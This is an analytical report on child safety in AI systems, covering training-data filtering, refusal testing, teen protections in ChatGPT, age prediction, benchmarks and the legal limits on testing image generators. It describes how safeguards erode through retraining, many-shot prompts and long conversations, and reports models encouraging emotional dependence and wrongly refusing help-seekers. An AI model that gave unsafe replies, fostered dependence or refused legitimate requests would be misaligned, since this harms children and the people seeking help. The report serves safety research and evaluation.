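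The two experiments seem to disagree, since filtering did nothing for Maini and colleagues but worked well for O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against propensities (tendencies to respond in a certain way). A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory method, but it can be insulting or go along with a bad request without any.

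To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one of which was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to retraining, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour. This is the result O'Brien and colleagues' explanation predicts, but the models were small, and they warn against assuming that large ones would behave the same way.

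If the explanation is right, filtering would do little to prevent the most obvious misuse of text, sexualised writing about children, because such writing requires no rare facts. A model that has read about children and has read adult fiction can probably combine the two, just as an image generator combines concepts from separate pictures. Removing abusive stories from the data is still worthwhile because it takes away direct examples the model could imitate, but the model would probably still be able to produce such writing.

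Grooming and extortion messages rely on flattery, secrecy and threats, which also appear throughout ordinary fiction and in guides that teach parents what to look for. Code for abusive tools mostly uses techniques that programmers need for lawful work.

Specialist knowledge that offenders share with each other, such as manuals on abusing children or avoiding detection, is the closest match to dangerous biology. It is precise and probably occurs in very few documents, so filtering could keep it out of a model for a long time, though the biology results may not transfer exactly.

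Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, and this matters more for grooming than for biology. Someone who gives the model a real conversation with a child has already supplied the details, and the model needs only ordinary social skill to continue it. Refusal training therefore has to be the main defence against grooming, with account monitoring and filters as backup.

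Over-filtering would also have different consequences. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which was acceptable because few people ask a chatbot about advanced virology. A word list for child abuse would flag survivors' memoirs, court judgments, charity leaflets and training for teachers. The classifier stage would therefore be essential, and its developers would have to train it to distinguish a manual for offenders from a guide to stopping them.

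### Can harmful text make a model easier to correct?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenges the filtering of training data most directly. It argues that a model trained on some toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, and that developers can then suppress toxicity more precisely.

Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents each concept i as a direction v_i in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other,

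E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all j ≠ i,

where each v has length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of the rest. If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units along the harmless concept's direction. In a very small test model, concepts with few training examples were the most entangled, and adding examples separated them.

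The main experiment used models with about a billion parameters. The researchers trained each one on the same amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, which made up as much as a quarter of the data. They then tried several ways to correct each model. The table gives automatic toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of test prompts, where lower is better.

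| Correction | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. A weakly steered model trained on some toxic data was less toxic than a strongly steered model trained on clean data, and its general language ability suffered much less. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training data was toxic, and shrank beyond that. Models also became steadily better at recognising toxic text as the researchers added more of it, which is relevant to using models to help moderators.

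Without correction, though, the toxic data made the model worse. That matters most for open-weight models, whose users can switch steering off. Preference training changes the weights and gave a large improvement, but Li and colleagues did not test whether that improvement would last after retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples improved the result by less than two points.

In this study, "toxic" meant language that an automatic scorer judged offensive, and the researchers call for tests of other kinds of harmful data. Writing that sexualises children is less like an insult than the word "toxic" suggests. A developer who kept it in the training data would also give the model real examples of what it must never write.

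The finding does count against deleting every document that mentions abuse, because a model needs some concept of abuse to recognise it. Survivors' accounts, news reports and safeguarding guides could supply that concept without the offender's point of view. Maini and colleagues' results are consistent with this approach, since training on their rephrased text produced a safer model than training on ordinary web text. Neither team compared protective and abusive writing as sources of this concept, and that experiment would be more useful to child safety than another test of insults.

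For now, the evidence supports removing manuals for offenders and sexual stories about minors, keeping factual and protective writing, and teaching the model during pretraining how to respond to the subject. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether developers do this. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Anthropic's model summaries from October 2026 are just as general, referring to "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

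### What recent system cards report

To judge how well a model refuses, a reader needs results from at least two kinds of test that use harmful requests and one that uses harmless requests. The first kind of harmful-request test is single-turn and has one request and one reply. The second is multi-turn, where a person or another model keeps talking and can approach the harmful request gradually, as an offender might. The test with harmless requests measures how often the model wrongly refuses, which developers call over-refusal.

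Multi-turn tests are usually harder to pass, and repeated attempts make them harder still. In one OpenAI test, a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts, so even a model that rarely fails a single attempt can fail the test.

One of Anthropic's system cards from June 2026 has a section on child safety evaluations, separate from the general tests of harmful and harmless requests. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released that month, Anthropic acknowledged "room for improvement in some areas of child safety". It also reported very low rates of wrongful refusal across its general safety tests.

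The company largely dealt with the child-safety problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation on its own website. This was quick and apparently effective, but it did not change the model's weights. A business that builds its own product on the same model does not automatically get those instructions, so its users might still encounter the original weakness.

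Anthropic reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, and that the website's instructions again improved its handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Those results cover harmful requests of all kinds, so they are only indirect evidence about child safety.

Anthropic's October summaries of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, give no child-safety figures and refer readers to the full system cards. The Haiku 5.5 summary does give figures for election-related tests, in which the model responded safely to all 300 harmful single requests and wrongly refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. Without added instructions, it behaved appropriately throughout 99% of the longer conversations, up from 93% for the previous Haiku model. Comparable figures for child exploitation would let readers compare models and see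 whether better refusal of harmful requests came with more wrongful refusals of people asking for help.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in September on difficult conversations based on real use. The company switched off the surrounding safeguards, so the results reflect the model alone. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor in every safety evaluation, and that it handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. The company warns that these scores do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because it chose cases that earlier models had handled badly.

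The card has a section on how the model treats users under 18, but none on adults who try to exploit them. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the model's high refusal rates on that set are not evidence about grooming or sexual stories. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has the same main headings for model safety and also lacks one for child exploitation.

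*Claude Opus 4.5*, an article by the commentator thezvi, criticized Google for describing tests in its overview of Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, without giving the results. The article made a milder version of the same complaint about Anthropic's 150-page card. Both the article and the Google model are old, so the criticism doesn't establish what Google has published about Gemini 4.

A low overall rate of wrongful refusal can also hide the cases that matter most for child protection. Suppose a developer keeps knowledge about abuse in a model so that it can help survivors, parents and teachers. The developer then tests the model on 1,000 harmless requests, including 20 from these groups asking about abuse. If the model refuses half of those 20 and answers everything else, its wrongful refusal rate is only 1%.

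## Training models to treat young users differently

Many of the people who ask chatbots sensitive questions are children. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, cites a 2026 survey in its test report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In that survey, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT.

The same answer may help one person and harm another, so developers can't protect these children by leaving an ability out of the model. An adult on a medically supervised crash diet may need to know exactly how it works, but a 13-year-old could use that explanation to starve herself. The model has to keep the knowledge, judge who is probably asking, and answer accordingly.

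It has to do this without knowing the user's age. Let q be the probability that the user is under 18, H the harm of giving a minor the adult answer, and L the loss from giving an adult the cautious answer. On average, the cautious answer does less damage when qH > (1 − q)L, which means

q > L / (H + L).

If the harm to a minor (H) is nine times the loss to an adult (L), the model should be cautious whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the user is a minor. For a spelling question, H is close to zero, so age hardly matters. Nobody can measure H and L exactly, but the formula shows why a developer might require much less evidence that a user is young to change an answer about dieting than to change one about homework.

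### A 14-year-old asks about extreme dieting

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a model for a plan to lose a lot of weight very quickly. The model should decline, explain why rapid weight loss is dangerous for a growing body, and encourage her to talk to a parent or doctor. It should still answer her ordinary questions about food. Developers have three main ways to get a model to respond like this.

Developers can train the behaviour into the model, using example conversations in which the right answer depends on signs of age. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes additional safety training of this kind for teenagers, covering subjects that include eating disorders and body image. A model trained this way can respond to a hint, such as a mention of a school year, whatever age is listed on the account. The behaviour also stays with the model when another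 company builds a product on it. But a child who gives no hint of her age may get the adult answer, and the developer has to retrain the model to correct a mistake in the training.

Alternatively, the service can add instructions to the conversation when it classifies the user as a minor. The model then doesn't have to infer the user's age, and the developer can rewrite the instructions within hours. But this depends on the service having the right age for the user. If a child registered as a 19-year-old, the service never adds the instructions.

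The third design puts the protection outside the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced written teen-safety policies that other developers can use to turn an open-weight safety model into a classifier. This kind of filter could stop a dangerous diet plan that the main model had written. But it can't write a better reply, and a crude filter might also block a message from a girl who says she has stopped eating and wants help. An age gate would keep her out of the service completely. The service then couldn't give her harmful advice, but it also couldn't detect that she is ill, and she may lie about her age or turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

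Experimental results favour telling the model the user's age. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested language models on realistic questions from children aged 7 to 11, and another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5. Scores rose by 8.6% to 46.8% when the wording suggested that a child was speaking, and by a further 9.9% to 30.4% when the model received the child's age. For example, a model that averaged 2.5 without any context might reach 3.0 with hints and 3.4 with a stated age. The models could evidently write more suitable replies than they gave by default. Hints alone did not produce the full improvement, so trained behaviour works better when the service also gives the model reliable information about age.

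### OpenAI's under-18 principles

OpenAI uses all three designs. Its written rules for teenagers date from December 2025, when it added a set of Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for users aged 13 to 17:

- put their safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
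- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat them as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
- set clear expectations

Under the principles, the model should take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous activities, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

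OpenAI extended the rules in August 2026 when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with its own settings, instructions, classifiers and parental controls. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes updated rules under which ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

The August system card was also OpenAI's first to include tests against these teen standards. Like the company's other safety tests, these tests use deliberately difficult cases.

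| Subject | Safe replies, previous model (June) | Safe replies, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

Scores for eating disorders improved the most but were the lowest in both columns, so the 14-year-old's question is among the harder ones for these models. OpenAI also reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, which is surprising for a rise of 17 percentage points, and the card gives no sample sizes that would explain it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*.

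### What testers found

Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts from July to September 2026, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to pause its marketing.

ChatGPT's replies about eating disorders were among the better results. On an account registered to a 13-year-old, it refused to set a minimum calorie target or help with rapid weight loss, recognised symptoms that signalled physical danger, and repeatedly told the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. It also refused all explicit requests for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch.

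The results for referrals were more mixed. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Any hotline, named professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

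For eating disorders, no reply in either period named a hotline, though the share that included some resource rose from 78% to 83%. Hotline referrals for suicide and self-harm fell from 88% to 77%, which is more worrying because a hotline matters most in those cases.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the teen version. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two testing periods, and OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models on 6 August, during the first period. The testers also did not calculate how often raters agreed.

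The rule about emotional dependence had little visible effect. Many replies were nearly identical before and after the launch. When a tester said that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT was more likely to suggest talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person than when it came from the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

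Alerts to parents were the weakest protection. OpenAI had extended them to cover eating disorders, but testers who described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts triggered none, even after an hour. Only four alerts arrived during the much longer main tests. OpenAI said that alerts work only after a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations and not on how serious one conversation is. This is plausible but based on very few alerts.

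### Predicting a user's age

All of OpenAI's teen settings depend on identifying which accounts belong to teenagers. Some users state their age when they sign up. For the rest, OpenAI uses a model that predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day it is active and the topics of conversation. OpenAI promised in December 2025 to choose the under-18 version whenever it was unsure. Adults it misclassifies as under 18 can prove their age through an outside identity service.

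Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers wrote as young adolescents about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. Some testers said they were 13, and ChatGPT repeated the age in its replies, but their accounts still received no additional protections.

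A few staged accounts can't show how often age prediction fails with real teenagers, and an adult may type "I'm 13" while writing a story. Still, a user who repeatedly states her age is one of the easier cases, and OpenAI's policy is to err towards the under-18 version. The test also revealed a problem with combining designs, because the model recognised a child from the conversation but this apparently did not affect the account's settings. Parents who see ChatGPT mention their child's age might wrongly assume that the teen protections are on.

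### The Model Spec after October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added guidance on context, oversight and human agency, and dropped most of its detailed style rules.

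Newsroom America reports no change to the Under-18 Principles. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Mowshowitz, compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in substance, with the strictest prohibitions unchanged. OpenAI also kept treating teenagers as a separate group. One day after the reorganisation, it announced that ChatGPT would give them narrower answers about weapons and security systems (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026).

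Under a new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). This general rule could affect how the model handles age. A user who writes "I'm 13" has stated her age, while one who mentions her school locker has only given a clue. If either asks about extreme dieting, the model may need to be careful.

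Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec keeps most rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A rule about dieting would not protect a 14-year-old if she could switch it off by asking, so the limits for minors have to be among the firm ones. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

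### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic restricts its consumer services to adults. When OpenAI published its principles, Anthropic was also working on a way to detect underage users, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT*. Anthropic's policy avoids the difficulty of designing a service for teenagers, but a 14-year-old who gets past the age limit is using a product meant for adults.

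Children can also lawfully reach Anthropic's models through other companies' products. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* requires additional safeguards from any developer whose product lets minors talk to its models. These may include age verification, content filtering and monitoring. Giving developers this responsibility makes sense because the maker of a tutoring app for schools knows far more about its users than Anthropic does, but protection varies with each developer's skill and budget. Training protective behaviour into the model would give children a minimum level of protection across all these products.

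Google offers Gemini to children and teenagers. News Flow's *Google Gemini dubbed ‘high risk’ for kids and teens*, a secondhand summary of an earlier assessment, reports that Google has specific policies for young users and consults outside experts. Google also admitted that some of Gemini's responses were not working as intended. According to the assessment, products for children should be designed around child development from the start, and adding filters to an adult product is not enough.

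An age limit does not guarantee better answers for teenagers who get past it. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental-health conditions that affect young people, although they had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide. The developers have since replaced the models it tested, so the finding is a poor guide to how these services compare now.

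### Benchmarks for young users

General safety tests mostly check whether a model refuses to provide things nobody should get. Since 2025, several research groups have built tests of whether models are safe for children specifically.

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) studied how pupils used and misused a chatbot introduced by their middle school, then tested whether six models would refuse unsuitable questions from children under different standing instructions. The results varied substantially, which is further evidence that instructions matter. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) separated children aged 7 to 12 from adolescents aged 13 to 17, and found serious weaknesses across eight families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All the models in both studies are now at least 18 months old, and the main commercial services now use newer ones.

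*SproutBench* (2025) covers 20 types of child-safety risk and tests whether replies support a child's development as well as avoid harm. That is closer to what the 14-year-old needs, since a bare refusal could avoid harm without helping her. But the benchmark uses Qwen-2.5, a now outdated language model, to score the replies.

The 2026 benchmarks address some of the gaps. The test by Arif and colleagues covers children who use chatbots despite being below the minimum age for most of them. The researchers also trained a model to give child-safe responses, an example of the first design. *CAREBench* (2026) covers adults who want help exploiting children and minors who may come to depend too much on AI. Models' performance varied widely across its categories, and situations involving relationships and dependency were persistently difficult. This agrees with Common Sense Media's findings on ChatGPT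 for Teens.

A responsible model should decline or redirect every prompt in *CAREBench*, so a model that turned away every child would get a perfect score. *CAREBench* acknowledges this limitation in its conclusion. Developers therefore need to pair the benchmark with a test of wrongful refusals that includes questions young people ask, such as how to recognise an eating disorder in a friend.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

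Most tests use a single question and reply, but a teenager may talk to a chatbot for hours. Arif and colleagues used a language model to play a child over several turns and found that the quality of replies fell by as much as 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5, almost a quarter of the range.

A likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. As the user adds messages, their framing makes up more of that text and an instruction at the start makes up less. The subject may also shift so gradually that no single message looks alarming. The 14-year-old might begin with healthy lunches, move on to a sports competition, and only later ask how little she can eat. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that conversations "may start out benign or exploratory" and then become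 more sensitive.

OpenAI's August system card gives an example of a problem that short tests miss. On the standard self-harm test, which scores only the final reply in a fixed dialogue, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4%, almost the same as the previous model's 93.7%. OpenAI also ran a test in which a simulated user kept responding to the model, and measured the share of all replies that were safe. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on this test, down from the previous model's 96.7%. At those rates, a conversation with 20 replies would contain about two unsafe ones on average, instead of fewer than one.

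The conversations were deliberately difficult and did not focus on minors. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The result therefore supports the need for long tests more strongly than the claim that the new model was more dangerous in practice.

Product features can fail over long periods too. ChatGPT for Teens may remind users to take a break, but testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared when testers split three-hour sessions across several chats. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the user to rate it.

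A service that erases earlier warning signs from its memory on request makes it harder for the model to recognise a pattern. After a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT responded that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

### Mistaken ages and lost privacy

One objection to age-dependent behaviour is that services will often get ages wrong. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them were adults and the age predictor misclassified 1% of those adults as teens, nine million adults would receive the teen version. Making the predictor less cautious would reduce that number but give more children the adult version.

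The usual remedy for adults mistaken for minors is age verification, but this reduces their privacy, and some will have good reasons not to give identity information to a company with which they discuss their health. Treating all users alike is not clearly better for adults, because a service without age settings must either restrict them as if they were teenagers or expose teenagers to everything. A possible compromise, based on the formula at the start of this section, is to let uncertainty about age change only the answers that could seriously harm a minor.

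Age prediction also affects children's privacy, since it involves analysing what they talk about and when. Common Sense Media found that teenagers had nearly the same privacy protections as adults, and that the default settings let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI promises on its help pages not to show advertisements to teenagers, but its legal documents contain no such commitment. A company could address much of this privacy concern by using the signals only to estimate age and then deleting them.

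Teenagers may want privacy from their parents as well. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents cannot read their child's conversations by default, and alerts include only the information needed to protect the child. This is a reasonable balance for most families, but an alert could endanger a child whose parent is abusive. Common Sense Media's own tests included the persona of a 14-year-old living with an abusive father. Faster alerts would help many children but might put some like her at greater risk.

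Parental controls also depend on parents using them. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* supports separate versions for minors in principle, but warns that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Protection that works without a parent's involvement is therefore especially important for children whose parents are absent or abusive.

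### Children's right to information

Children have a right to information as well as to protection. Article 13 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives them the freedom to seek and receive information, and Article 16 protects their privacy. A chatbot that refuses to discuss contraception, sexual orientation or abuse may leave a child with worse sources or none. OpenAI's new limits on weapons questions apply even to chats that seem harmless, so they might affect a pupil writing about a war.

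In its 2021 guidance on the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which interprets the Convention, accepts controls that keep harmful material from children but says they should not restrict children's access to information more generally. It also opposes routine or indiscriminate surveillance of children. UNICEF's 2021 guidance on AI similarly asks developers to protect children's safety and privacy while supporting their development. These positions favour a model that adapts its answers for young people over one that refuses their questions or excludes them.

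Tests of ChatGPT for Teens suggest that a model can refuse sexual role-play and still give teenagers generally suitable advice on friendships, puberty and coming out. It was less successful at adapting to a child's growing maturity, which the Convention also requires adults to respect. Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference in how it treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Earlier research by the same organisation, reported in KPUG 1170's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. A single set of rules for all teenagers may therefore be too strict for the oldest and too loose for the youngest.

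Ideas about what suits a given age also differ between countries. Common Sense Media ran all its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area, and *CAREBench* covers only English. Arif and colleagues found uneven safety across languages and national settings. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) presents a benchmark for Chinese adolescents that includes single questions and longer conversations. Of the 13 open-weight models tested, even the best gave some harmful replies. The benchmark uses invented scenarios and an automatic judge, and the paper warns that a good score does not make a model suitable for unsupervised use by adolescents.

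Local benchmarks can help developers avoid imposing one country's norms on every child, but local norms can also conflict with children's rights, for example where adults want to keep children from learning about abuse or sexual health. A worldwide rule is easiest to justify for extreme dieting, because it endangers growing bodies in every country. Answers to questions about alcohol depend more on local law, which a model could take into account if it knows the user's country.

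## Testing a model when the test itself may be a crime

Common Sense Media tested how ChatGPT treats teenagers by sending it thousands of messages and reading the replies. Safety researchers can't use that method to find out whether an image generator will make sexual images of a child. In most countries, making such an image is a crime even for someone checking a safeguard, so a tester could commit an offence whenever the safeguard fails.

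Developers can therefore describe what they did to a model more easily than they can prove that it worked. They can clean the training data, erase a concept or train the model to refuse, but they can't lawfully ask the finished model for abuse images and count how often it complies.

Showing convincingly that a model rarely produces abuse images would also take many attempts. A tester who tries n times and never gets one can rule out only success rates above about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million attempts. A test like this can find a weakness only by creating illegal material. If the true rate were 0.1%, 3,000 attempts would produce three abuse images on average.

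### What US law allows

Kale and colleagues set out what four groups may do with abuse material in the United States.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have access to it | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on it | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

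The exceptions for developers are narrow. Companies must report and retain abuse material they find. In certain cases, they may also turn material detected on their own platforms into embeddings and train a detector on those. For more direct access, they need to partner with a hotline or the police, as OpenAI did with NCMEC to build its classifier.

The last row matters most for testing. A hotline's analysts know abuse material better than almost anyone, but they may not prompt an image generator to see whether it produces any. The police may do this, but they often lack the money or technical skill. Independent academics have no more right to do it than the general public, even though outside researchers found many of the problems with public datasets and models.

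Privacy law adds a smaller obstacle. The US and the EU both restrict the use of children's personal data, so a team has to be careful about where it gets even ordinary photographs of children, such as those used to train an age detector.

### Why the usual safety methods don't fit

Kale and colleagues mainly argue that existing AI safety research relies on kinds of access that law and ethics rule out for child abuse. To make a model safer, researchers normally collect examples of a harm, train a defence on them, test the defence by attacking the model, and publish a benchmark so that others can compare results. Security teams can do all of this for malicious software because they can lawfully write examples of it and train on them. Most teams that work on abuse imagery are not allowed to collect the examples or carry out the attack, and they have no public benchmark.

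The same problem affects defences that don't change the model. Some researchers make tiny alterations to a photograph so that AI software fails to edit it, which could protect family pictures that parents post online. To test whether this stops someone from "undressing" a child in the picture, a researcher would have to try to do it.

Some difficulties would remain even if the law changed. People who review abuse images risk lasting trauma, so a company can't solve the problem just by hiring more reviewers. Offenders also work together to get around safeguards, while developers describe their safeguards publicly only in general terms. Outside researchers therefore have to guess both what offenders will try and which safeguards they will face.

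Kale and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that child safety needs only firmer and more consistent use of existing methods. Its supporters could point out that managing data, filtering content, attacking one's own model and monitoring its use are also the standard ways to counter disinformation and extremist content. Kale and colleagues reply that the legal restrictions create extra obstacles, some of which call for entirely new techniques.

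The case for firmer use of existing methods is stronger for preventing harm than this reply suggests. Hash matching and removing adult content are lawful today, and many developers of open-weight models don't report doing either. If they started, they would probably protect more children in the next year than a new research technique would. But these methods don't show a developer whether the result is good enough. They also don't help make a model resist retraining, since most methods for that need harmful examples to train on.

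According to Kale and colleagues, a third group thinks policy could make new techniques unnecessary by removing the legal barriers to existing ones. The UK is the clearest test of that idea. Until such laws take effect, developers' two lawful options are to test with a stand-in or to examine a model without letting it finish a picture.

### Testing with a lawful stand-in

Kale and colleagues write that developers report either testing proxy concepts or avoiding this kind of testing entirely. The experiment with children wearing glasses is an example of proxy testing.

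Let r_p be the model's success rate on the proxy and r_t its success rate on real abuse imagery. The tester measures r_p but wants to know whether r_t is small. A low r_p is reassuring only if the real target is at least as hard for the model as the proxy, so that

r_t ≤ r_p.

In the United States, only the police are allowed to check this inequality directly, so other testers have to rely on argument. The argument is fairly good when the proxy is glasses, because the training data is more likely to contain direct examples of the proxy than of abuse. A rare proxy, such as a child in a deep-sea diving suit, could make a model look safe only because the proxy is hard to generate.

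Proxies are better for comparing two versions of a model than for certifying one. Even then, the proxy has to involve the ability that the safeguard changes. A test that asks for a picture of a child in glasses will detect the loss if a developer removes pictures of children, but it will show no change if the developer removes sexual content instead, however well the removal worked. A proxy can't test refusals either, since training a model to refuse sexual requests about minors shouldn't make it refuse to produce a picture of a child in glasses.

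Developers can test some parts of a system directly. For example, they can disconnect a prompt filter from the image generator and send it harmful requests to see which ones it blocks, without producing any images. This test is limited because the requests a safety team invents may not resemble what offenders write. Kale and colleagues want companies to share what they learn from real misuse through trusted organisations, so that each team doesn't have to guess.

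A developer can also check separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw adult nudity, where that is lawful. If it can do both, the developer should assume it can combine them, since researchers have shown that image models combine concepts they never saw together. This may wrongly rule out some models that could not combine the two, but for child safety that is better than missing one that could. Passing the test is less informative for an image editor, because the user supplies the photograph of the child.

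### Examining a model without producing a picture

An image-free test looks for signs of a harmful ability inside the model. Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, look for them in the weights of small add-ons that people train for image generators. Suriyakumar and colleagues measure a model's internal responses. Kale and colleagues suggest inspecting a diffusion model partway through generating an image and stopping it before it finishes.

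This is possible because a diffusion model's prediction of the noise at any step implies a rough guess at the final picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)) / √a_t.

Here x_t is the partly noisy picture, ε_θ is the predicted noise, and a_t measures how much of the picture remains at step t, from nearly 0 when x_t is almost pure noise to nearly 1 when it is almost clean. Early guesses are blurred, but a program may already be able to tell from the numbers behind them what the model is about to draw, and could then stop the model without showing anyone a picture.

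Stopping early might not remove all the legal risk. British law on indecent images of children covers stored data that someone could convert into such an image, as well as the image itself. A tester who saved a half-finished picture could struggle to prove that the law didn't cover it.

Image-free tests are also hard to validate. Researchers need some models that can definitely produce abuse images and some that can't, to check that a detector tells them apart. Looking for the harmful ones exposes researchers to legal risk, so they build and check their detectors with proxies, and the uncertainty about proxies applies here too. Kale and colleagues say nobody has yet explored using interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, to audit models for the ability to produce these images. Researchers can extract training pictures from a model, which could reveal whether it has memorised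 a known victim's image, but current techniques rely on prompting for the material and so would break US law.

Despite these problems, image-free tests could be very useful to a platform that hosts thousands of other people's models. The platform doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to delay an upload and ask a specialist to look at it. Some platforms already compare uploads with a list of hashes of known abusive models, but this finds only exact copies. A detector that recognised what a model had learned could also find new abusive models. A clean result would be much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the model might be harmful in a way the detector doesn't recognise.

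### The UK's offence for image generators

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, as Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) notes. Section 72 makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. According to the text published by the UK government, a "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a model, an add-on or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

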